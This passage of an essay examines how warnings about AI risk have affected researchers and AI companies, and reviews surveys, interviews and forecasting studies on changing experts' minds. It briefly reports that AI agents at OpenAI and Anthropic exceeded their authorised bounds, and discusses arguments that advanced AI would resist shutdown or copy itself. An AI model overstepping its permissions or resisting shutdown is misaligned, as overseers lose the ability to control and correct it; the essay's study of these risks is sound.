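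The survey may also miss some of the best-informed people, because researchers at the leading companies publish less than they used to. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a set of 25 interviews, found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at those companies.

Many researchers who believed AI was dangerous still didn't want to slow its development. Half the respondents in 2024 saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but only 34% thought slower development would be best over the next five years, and another 34% preferred faster development. Many evidently thought the benefits were worth the risk, or that slowing down wouldn't reduce it. Respondents were also more worried about other harms, with 83% substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, compared with 46% for powerful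 AI that pursues badly chosen goals.

Opinion may have changed since then, but there is little good evidence. The publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The sample is too small and too loosely chosen to show whether support has grown.

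### New work, new jobs and breakable promises

The clearest change in what AI researchers do is the growth of safety research. People now work full time on aligning systems with human intentions, finding out what happens inside neural networks, and testing models for dangerous abilities. Hardly any such jobs existed in 2009. Some would have appeared without the argument over AI risk, because companies need their products to follow instructions, but companies have much less commercial reason to study whether a model could escape their control.

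Some of that research also made AI more useful. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. They saw this as a step towards safe AI, and OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful enough for public use. Christiano has argued that the work sped AI up only a little. Still, persuading researchers to work on safety won't necessarily slow AI development.

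The danger has also affected where people work, leading some to stay at AI laboratories and others to leave. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at at least 10%, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Both spoke in interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which Smartmania describes in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Palisade admits that it found its speakers through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented among them. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her salary.

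In September 2026 Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were racing to build systems they couldn't control. Evan Hubinger, who leads research on controlling future systems at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but stayed. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Coxon's departure drew far more public attention than an internal objection would have, but it ended whatever influence he had inside the company, and a company can usually replace a researcher who resigns.

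Company policies looked like the most promising change, since they bind more than one person. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published similar frameworks. But each company wrote its own rules and could rewrite them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer commit to stopping if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Joliot-Curie's group had raised the same problem with the 1939 secrecy plan.

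### Companies founded out of worry

The most serious objection to the campaign is that it helped create the companies now racing to build the technology. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, said the following year that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both publicly warned about AI before they helped found OpenAI in 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google, which had bought DeepMind. In 2021 Dario Amodei and others left OpenAI and founded Anthropic because they wanted a company more focused on safety. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, Amodei later put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

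Altman has confirmed part of this objection. In 2023 he wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and one of the earliest to warn about AI, had got many people interested in building human-level AI, helped DeepMind find funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had wanted the opposite. Ambitious listeners could learn from his warnings that the technology was possible and enormously powerful without accepting his advice. The British calculation that a bomb needed only a little uranium had much the same effect.

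Anthropic replies that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. Szilard and Einstein reasoned similarly about Germany in 1939. The reply is coherent, but whether it is right depends on how much a new competitor speeds up everyone else.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds the decisive system and 10% if a careful one does. A careful newcomer with a 30% chance of getting there first lowers the overall risk by 3 percentage points. But if its entry also makes its rivals hurry, and this raises the risk by more than 3 points whoever wins, the newcomer increases the overall risk. The gain also shrinks if the newcomer displaces another company founded to be careful. This is a problem for the founders' argument, because OpenAI was a response to DeepMind and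 Anthropic a response to OpenAI.

ChatGPT set off much of the present AI race, and it came from OpenAI, whose founders started it partly out of fear of AI. Warnings about AI therefore probably brought the race forward, though nobody can say by how much or whether other founders would have been less careful. The warnings did not create modern AI. Hinton and two of his students made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, and Google and Facebook set up AI laboratories for ordinary commercial reasons.

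Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and compares humanity's chances to a coin toss, rejects the companies' reasoning on different grounds. He thinks they exaggerate how much the race is a coordination problem, and that any of them could stop on its own. Doing so would lose the company money and influence, but the claim that it has no choice is too strong.

### The summer of 2026

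In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. Unlike most signatories of earlier statements, they were building the systems they warned about and stood to lose their own projects.

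The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down. A signatory could want the option of a slowdown while believing it might never be necessary. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate, and wanted them to start designing ways to do so without waiting for the government.

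That makes the statement useful even if it changed nobody's mind. An employee who privately favours a slowdown may assume that colleagues and rivals don't, and so keep quiet. Once a thousand such employees say so together, each knows that the others would listen. Stephanie Chan, another signatory, wrote that the speed of progress had repeatedly surprised her over the past few years, even though she kept revising her predictions.

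In September, Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, and Altman said OpenAI would match that commitment. The other two need agreement from competitors and governments.

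Over the same summer, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after incidents in which their AI agents went beyond what the companies had authorised. These pauses meet the test of success better than any statement does, because the companies stopped work they had planned. But the pauses were partial and mostly short, and they followed a warning event, whereas Berg and his colleagues had asked a whole field to wait before anything had gone wrong.

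The argument may still have shaped how the companies reacted. Earlier warnings had drawn people into the field, and the companies employed some of them to look for such behaviour. A company without such staff might have fixed the fault and carried on.

### The reasons of the unpersuaded

LeCun's main objection is now that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). If he is right, the present race is less dangerous than it looks. But his objection doesn't apply to other methods, and he has founded a company to develop one. His reassurance about those methods rests on his older claim that people can design machines without dangerous drives.

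Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks companies can manage the risks without an industry-wide slowdown. In September 2026 he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The delay is evidence that a company will sometimes put safety first, but it doesn't show what Meta would do if a delay let a rival get far ahead, the situation that worried the signatories of the July statement. Zuckerberg has a great deal of money at stake, though so do the executives who called for restraint.

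Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction can't be proved or disproved. "Scientific claims require falsifiability," she told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. She is right that nobody can safely test the prediction of extinction itself, but researchers can test some of the steps leading to it, such as whether a model resists being shut down. Her criticism is fair when a prediction includes no steps that can be tested.

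In the same report, Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, questioned one route to extinction. He thinks an AI system that designed a deadly virus would very probably fail to produce it, because laboratory biology depends on many conditions being exactly right. His dismissal is informed, because he identifies the step he expects to fail. But it does not rule out other routes, and a system with human help would face fewer of these laboratory obstacles.

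It has become harder for sceptics to argue that advanced AI is far off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. AI experts had expected slower progress, and expert forecasters without a background in AI did worse. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had a stake in the result because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he found that his own forecasts were also too slow. Fast progress leaves less time to find out whether AI is dangerous, though it doesn't prove that the danger is real.

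### Had the technology already set?

AI was easiest to redirect before about 2015, when a few laboratories did most of the ambitious work and little money depended on it. At that time, researchers agreed only that safety deserved study. By the time thousands of them saw a serious chance of catastrophe, companies had built an industry around the technology. The 2026 AI100 report says investment in AI infrastructure is unprecedented in scale and speed and is propping up parts of the American economy.

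The market's reaction to the US midterm elections in November 2026 gave an idea of how much now depends on AI. After a sweeping Democratic victory raised the prospect of stricter rules, Nvidia's shares fell by 9.3% and the Nasdaq by 5.5% in a day, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*. A banking executive quoted in the article expected data centres already under construction to keep progress on track through 2028, whatever politicians did about new ones. A bill to pause data-centre construction had been in committee since June.

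AI can still be controlled, however, because a small number of American and Chinese organisations develop the most advanced systems, and they all need specialised chips that few companies can make. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who runs a non-profit on AI risk, argues that restrictions should target those chips. He also claims, in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026), that voters want a pause on AI itself. CFCs had few producers too, but manufacturers could replace many of the chemicals cheaply, while nobody has an equally profitable substitute for more powerful AI.

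Researchers therefore can no longer change the technology's course just by agreeing among themselves, as the biologists did in 1974. The employees who signed the July statement seem to have understood this, since they addressed their request to the US government.

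## What do interviews, surveys and trials show about changing experts' minds?

A single conversation probably changes an expert's estimate of a danger only a little, but it may prompt a minority of willing listeners to do something new at work. Most of the direct evidence concerns AI, because some people worried about AI have tried to measure how persuasive they are. Much of it predates 2025, and the largest set of interviews took place before ChatGPT's release, when researchers had seen far less of what AI could do.

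### An hour with a researcher

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates picked 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences, and found the other five through informal recommendations. The invitation offered payment and asked how researchers saw the future of AI, without mentioning safety.

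During the interview, Gates put two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. The researchers split fairly evenly on both. Those who disagreed often said that developers would fix such problems in the normal course of their work or catch them in testing. Many assumed that someone else, such as the government or the leading companies, was already dealing with the problem.

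Five to six months after the interviews, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about a dozen people, said it had led them to do something new at work. ChatGPT came out after they replied, so it can't have influenced their answers.

The results are encouraging for an hour's conversation, but probably overstate its effect on a typical researcher. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the people emailed agreed to take part, and that those who did tended to be friendly, sociable, short of money or keen to talk about their work. At that rate, a hundred emails would produce at most five interviews and less than one report of a new action.

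The follow-up also relied on self-reports. Researchers were asked only whether the hour-long interview had had a lasting effect, so one who had become more sceptical could truthfully answer yes. The person asking had also interviewed and paid them, which may have made some reluctant to say that the interview had made no difference.

The study also had no control group of similar researchers whom Gates did not interview, so nobody can say how many of the 15% would have done something new in those months anyway.

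Gates asked 58 people during the interview whether they had changed their mind about anything. The 24 who said yes were more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49). That share is inflated, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated. People's opinions of the two arguments, and when they expected human-level AI, did not help predict whether the interview would affect them.

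Researchers' stated interest was a poor guide to whether they later acted. Of the 55 who discussed whether they might work on aligning AI with human intentions, 13 were potentially interested, but none of the people who later reported a new action had expressed such interest in the interview. Those who might be interested wanted a specific research question close to their existing skills. Some of the others said the problem wasn't theirs to solve, or that they would need to see examples in current systems first.

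Some apparently firm beliefs changed during the interview. Thirty researchers said at some point that human-level AI would never happen, but nine of them also gave a date for it. Gates checked four of the nine transcripts and found that the date came later in the conversation, which suggests that those researchers had reconsidered. They may have given the question little thought before. That kind of doubt should be easier to change than a worked-out objection like Bethe's to the idea that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

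Researchers at higher-ranked universities tended to find the two arguments more convincing, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Gates tested many such relationships without correcting for the number of tests, so this one could be due to chance.

### Liking a warning and being moved by it

Gates and Burns (2022) also showed several introductions to AI safety to 28 AI researchers, randomly selected from those who had published at leading conferences, for *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* The researchers rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was.

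The researchers' favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who works on machine learning. A talk by Gates and an essay by the AI researcher Sam Bowman came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman and Stuart Russell. They tended not to like essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which were popular among effective altruists. The researchers wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical arguments and an emphasis on extinction or fear.

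These preferences are useful to anyone choosing what to send a sceptic, but they don't show what persuades sceptics. Several commenters pointed out when Gates and Burns published the results that Steinhardt's posts say little about catastrophe. Someone could agree with all of them and carry on as before. One commenter guessed that a researcher would learn more about the actual argument from Gates's talk, which is entirely about alignment and existential risk. Another wanted to repeat the test with the authors' names swapped, to see how much their standing in the field affected the result. The ranking is only a rough guide, because it comes from 28 people and includes Gates's own talk.

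One argument for starting with something uncontroversial is that a researcher who gets interested in how AI systems acquire unexpected abilities may go on to consider the dangers without prompting. But an introduction that leaves out everything a sceptic would dispute may please everyone without changing anyone's mind.

Severin Field's survey, which he ran later, did test whether reading changes opinions. Field asked his respondents how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. Software then randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings, and they rated the statements again. The readings were:

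- an excerpt from Stuart Russell on the difficulty of aligning AI, from an essay whose title borrows Rutherford's word "moonshine";
- a warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mainly about other technologies;
- a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher;
- a magazine article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which served as the control because it mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

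After reading, people were slightly less likely to think the risks were overstated and slightly more likely to think researchers should be concerned. But the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The readings also had similar effects, though one was a frightening scenario and another an ordinary magazine article, so the shift may come from answering the same questions twice.

Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four, but it did not measurably change their views more than the other three did. Some respondents complained that the text they read extrapolated naively from past trends.

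The test was too small to rule out a modest effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. By a rough calculation, the test could reliably detect only a shift of about half a point or more in the average answer on the five-point scale, which is a lot to expect from five minutes' reading. Field also did not follow people up, so he would have missed anyone who changed their mind after thinking about the argument for a month.

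More recent evidence suggests that an argument has most effect on people who haven't heard it before. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions, in an event that lasted about an hour. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 people gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from about 51% to 57%.

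| Familiarity with the arguments beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The "experts" rated their own knowledge of the arguments and may not have been AI researchers. Only two of the ten changed their answer, which is too few to show that experts react against such talks. They had presumably heard most of the talk's content before, and the part that was new to them may have been Kestin's counterarguments.

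Everyone at the event had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no control group. Kestin and Soares collected the second set of answers straight after the talk, when people were most likely to feel some pressure to agree, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own speech. The average of 6 points is therefore probably close to the most that a talk of this kind would shift lasting opinion. The limit may be higher for an argument that is new even to specialists, as the one about mirror life was to the immunologists and ecologists who first heard it.

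### Does unfamiliarity explain the doubt?

If newcomers change their minds most easily, sceptics may simply not know the arguments, and Field found some support for this. He asked respondents about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as avoiding being switched off. He found that 63% had at most heard of the term. Those who knew it better were less likely to say that people overstate the catastrophic risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

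The relationship is weak, however. With a correlation of −0.23, familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The difference looks bigger for some other pairs of questions. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn our AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

Even a strong correlation between familiarity with AI safety ideas and concern about AI wouldn't show that teaching the ideas would persuade anyone. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and those who find the first article unconvincing are likely to stop there. Concern would then lead to familiarity, and a compulsory course might teach sceptics the ideas without changing their minds.

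The make-up of the sample could also produce the pattern. About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship he had taken part in. They knew the vocabulary from their jobs and were much more worried than the other respondents. Suppose a survey of 100 people includes 10 safety researchers who all know a term, only one of whom thinks the risks are overstated. Of the other 90, 20 know the term and 70 don't, and 45% of each group think the risks are overstated. Knowing the term makes no difference among those 90, but in the whole sample, 33% of the people who know it think the risks are overstated, compared with 45% of those who don't.

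Field's questions also measured vocabulary, and respondents could understand and accept much of an idea without knowing its name. Most barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs.

The best way to test whether ignorance explains scepticism is to make sure some sceptics understand the arguments, then ask for their views again. A forecasting group did almost exactly this in 2023.

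### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides work together to find and test the sources of their disagreement. The 11 worried participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in effective altruism. The 11 sceptics were two specialists and nine "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects.

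For eight weeks in April and May 2023, sceptics and people worried about AI risk read, wrote forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants said their estimates changed for reasons unrelated to the arguments they heard during the project.

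Neither low effort nor misunderstanding explains this lack of progress well. The participants put in long hours, and both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. One reader of the results noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point in the worried group's own account, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Still, these sceptics hardly changed their minds, despite understanding the case far better than most of Field's respondents could have.

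However, nine of the 11 sceptics were not AI specialists, so the study is better evidence about careful outsiders than about the people who build the technology. Superforecasters also have no careers in AI to protect, so it is hard to blame the sceptics' doubts on money or status, as Yampolskiy does with AI researchers' doubts.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and focused on those that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted to see this happen before they believed a theoretical argument about it. The worried participants said they would be less worried if years of progress passed without such a finding.

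Even a good crux like this one can leave most of a disagreement unresolved. The invented figures below are for a worried participant who puts the chance that the evaluators will find such abilities at 50%, and a sceptic who puts it at 10%.

| | Estimate now | If evaluators find the abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Sceptic | 0.12% | 0.75% | 0.05% |
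| Gap, in percentage points | 19.9 | 24.3 | 15.0 |

In this example, a dangerous finding multiplies the sceptic's estimate by six, but the gap still widens. Neither person expects their own estimate to change on average, since each figure in the first column already allows for both outcomes. Each expects the gap to narrow only because they think the result will probably surprise the other. The sceptic expects the gap to shrink by about 4 points on average, while the worried participant expects it to shrink by only 0.3.

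In the actual study, one of the strongest cruxes was expected to close about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%, of a 22.7-point gap. The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped for more, but notes that if one question could settle so large a disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less. In a related project, the institute interviewed experts to find more informative questions. Judging by eight superforecasters' answers, those questions were on average nine times as informative about extinction as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

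The two groups' best cruxes also mostly differed. The worried participants' best cruxes were about alignment and whether research on it would succeed, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. A worried researcher who explains why alignment is difficult may therefore do little to change a sceptic's mind. The near-term economic effects of AI, and progress in many of its abilities, were weak cruxes for both groups, although people often argue about them.

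Much of the disagreement was about speed. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human thinking in most economically relevant work by 2100, and the worried participants gave 88%. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance that, over the next thousand years, AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, not far below the worried group's 40%.

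Different habits of thought lay behind the dates. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps. The worried participants started from the extinction of large animals on most continents after humans arrived. More evidence about AI won't easily settle which starting point is better. A highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that people rely on those they trust when they can't settle a question themselves.

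An earlier, larger exercise ended the same way. From June to October 2022, the institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 superforecasters and subject specialists. It rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the specialists' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead them to agree. The two groups still disagreed, even though they had money at stake and months to discuss the threats.

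By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The two groups had been about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But both had underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI models went on to achieve on three tests:

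| Test | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The specialists gave the actual results 2 to 3.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the pace of AI, but a much weaker reason to trust them less on extinction. Someone who is wrong about how quickly models will learn mathematics can still be right that they won't kill everyone, which is probably why such tests were weak cruxes in 2023. The sceptics had asked for demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and AI agents have since exceeded their authority at OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would be worth asking the same 22 people again.

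Adversaries also fail to convert one another on subjects other than AI. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and related fields. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. One participant said that people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". None of the scholars thought the results had supported the other side more than their own, and five complained that their opponents hadn't moved far enough.

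Unlike the people arguing about AI, those scholars could run an experiment to test their competing predictions. They had also finished or nearly finished their projects. Nobody who had abandoned one replied to Isch and colleagues, so the true rate of persuasion may well be lower. Most valued the experience, and 27 of the 29 said they would do it again, though nine of those would do so only under particular conditions. Arguing with an opponent mostly improved their understanding of when each theory held, which is useful even if nobody changes their mind.

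### Changed minds or new people?

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth becomes accepted because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. If he was right, trying to persuade senior sceptics is a waste of time, and a dangerous technology may well mature before they retire.

In *Planck's Principle* (1978), David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested whether younger scientists accept new ideas more readily than older ones, using British scientists' response to Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. They looked at which scientists had accepted the evolution of species by 1869, ten years after the book was published. Younger scientists were somewhat more likely to have accepted it, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation, and the older scientists who accepted it did so about as quickly as the younger ones.

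The acceptance of evolution shows that scientists with long careers behind them can change their minds about a central question in their field. But they had a decade to consider a book full of evidence, and the question was about the past. Most of them could also accept evolution without stopping their research. Someone warning about a technology that doesn't exist yet has less evidence to offer, and may be asking experts to stop their work.

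*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), a study of modern biomedical research by Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin, gives more support to Planck. It compares research areas where an eminent life scientist died while still active with similar areas whose leading figures lived, a control group that Gates lacked. After the death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the area, while other people published about 8% more. The additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many came from researchers new to the area.

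Azoulay and his colleagues counted papers, so they can't tell whether anyone changed their mind. Their results suggest that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a living leader in a field. A sceptical leader may therefore hold back research on a danger without arguing against it, because younger scientists choose other subjects. By the same reasoning, a leader who says the subject is worth studying could have a large effect, even without being convinced that the danger is real.

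The two studies are compatible. Individuals can change their minds, and a field can also change because different people enter it. AI Impacts' surveys can't separate these two effects in AI, because AI Impacts questioned a new and usually larger group of researchers each time. Some of the rise in support for safety research may have come from new researchers who were already worried when they entered the field.

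### The effect to expect from one conversation

One conversation probably won't much change a specialist's estimate of the danger if they already know the arguments. The sceptics in the 2023 project changed their estimates by 0.02 percentage points after a median of 80 hours, and none of the ten self-described experts at Harvard became more worried. A willing listener who is new to the subject could plausibly raise their estimate by several percentage points, but nobody has shown that such a change lasts.

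Effects on action are harder to estimate. Gates's 15% is probably too high for willing listeners, because it comes from self-reports with no control group. A reasonable guess is that 5–10% of them would do something at work that they otherwise wouldn't have, though some may do no more than read a paper. There is no evidence about people who would have ignored the invitation.

Even the lower figure could make conversations worthwhile. If one in twenty leads to a new action, getting that action takes about 17 hours of 50-minute conversations. That is little time if the action is a professor starting a research project, though finding twenty willing listeners might take 400 emails.

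A proper trial would randomly choose which volunteers to talk to first, then check months later what everybody had done. It would need about 430 people in each group to detect fairly reliably a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of people taking new action. Gates interviewed 97 people, and Field had about 22 for each reading.

A trial would also have to follow experts for long enough to detect a delayed change of mind. After Pollack's telephone call in 1971, Berg took about six months to decide to postpone his tumour-virus experiment, so a questionnaire on the evening of the call would have recorded no effect.

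## Which ways of bringing sceptics into the debate work best?

The best way to bring sceptical experts into the debate depends on why they are sceptical. A private conversation or an invitation to refute the warning suits experts who dispute the facts, while regular questions about their own decisions suit those who think dealing with the danger is somebody else's job. Nobody has run a trial that compares these methods, and most of the evidence comes from cases in which people used several at once.

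| Method | Sceptics it suits | How it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Private approach by a respected peer | Those who doubt the danger and fear looking foolish | They can reconsider without an audience |
| Invitation to refute the warning | Those who think the technology impossible or harmless | They have to name the step that fails |
| Joining disciplines | Those who know only part of the subject | Other specialists supply the missing facts |
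| Technical paper in the field's own terms | Those who think the technology impossible or far off | They can check the calculation |
| Scenario exercise | Those who trust existing controls | They see conditions in which the controls fail |
| Social scientist in the laboratory | Those who think it isn't their job | They notice choices they are already making |
| Staged approval | Any, including those who never change their minds | Money or permission depends on their answers |
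| Open letter | Those who agree privately but keep quiet | They learn that others agree |

### When the dispute is about facts

Sceptics can concede an argument more easily in private. Robert Pollack's telephone call led Paul Berg to postpone his tumour-virus experiment, and the warning about mirror life spread through private conversations among specialists. But privacy doesn't make up for a missing argument. Leo Szilard spoke privately to George Thomson and Patrick Blackett about a chain reaction, and failed to persuade them because he couldn't name an element that would sustain one. Private conversations also probably look more effective in the record than they were, since a scientist who shrugs off a colleague's call has little reason to mention it in a memoir.

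Asking sceptical experts to refute a warning makes use of their expertise. This persuaded several of the biologists who tried to refute the warning about mirror life, whereas eight weeks of argument in the 2023 forecasting project barely changed the AI sceptics' views. One likely reason is that the biologists were checking steps in their own subjects, such as whether immune cells would detect a mirror-image protein. The forecasters were arguing about the whole future of a technology, which no participant could settle by knowing more about one part of it. People issuing a warning should therefore break it into steps and ask specialists to try to refute each one. The invitation is fair only if they also say beforehand which findings would make them withdraw the warning.

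A technical paper works well for experts who think a technology is impossible, because they can check it alone and at their own pace. But such a paper can also persuade potential builders, as Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls' calculation for the uranium bomb showed. It should therefore go first to readers who could do something about the danger.

### When experts trust the existing controls

RAND Europe, a research institute, has used scenarios to test how well existing rules would cope with mirror life. In one, the tools of synthetic biology spread widely through society. In another, political tension leads a state to seek a new biological weapon. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) cites Sana Zakaria, who leads research on emerging technology at RAND Europe, as saying that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation might be enough. After hearing the scenarios, many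 of the experts thought current controls were insufficient.

One would expect this reaction if the scenarios addressed the right doubt. Someone who trusts self-regulation usually pictures responsible colleagues in well-run laboratories, and the scenarios describe people who don't fit that picture. By contrast, the vivid account of the near future in Severin Field's survey had no measurable effect on AI researchers, many of whom doubted that such a future would come.

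However, Zakaria's account is the only evidence, and he doesn't say how many experts changed their minds or whether they did anything about it afterwards. RAND has since proposed a strategy to prevent anyone from creating mirror life, so it is not a neutral judge of its own exercise.

Scenarios can also be more persuasive than they should be. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If a scenario depends on four independent events, each with a 50% chance, it has about a 6% chance of happening as told. In a fair exercise, experts would estimate how likely each event is, and some of the scenarios would be ones in which the controls work.

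When people say it is too early to act, Zakaria also asks them what signs show that it is too early, and who is responsible for watching for signs that it no longer is. A sceptic can answer without agreeing that the danger is real, and the answer gives both sides signs to watch for.

### When it seems to be somebody else's job

Scientists who accept the facts may still believe that others should deal with the consequences of their research. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, in *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, argue that this view overlooks a way round the Collingridge dilemma. Researchers keep making choices about materials, methods and aims between the funders' early decisions and the regulators' late ones. But engineers learn to exclude wider concerns to make their problems manageable, and they are reluctant to discuss criticism that doesn't help them make a decision.

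Erik Fisher, a social scientist at Arizona State University, organised a project to find out whether questioning researchers regularly would help. Social scientists and philosophers, most of them doctoral students, joined 30 laboratories working on nanotechnology, synthetic biology, neuroscience and other new fields in 13 countries. Each visitor was meant to stay for 12 weeks and repeatedly ask researchers what they were trying to achieve in their current work, what problems they had met, what they could do differently and whom the results might affect. The researchers decided for themselves whether to change anything.

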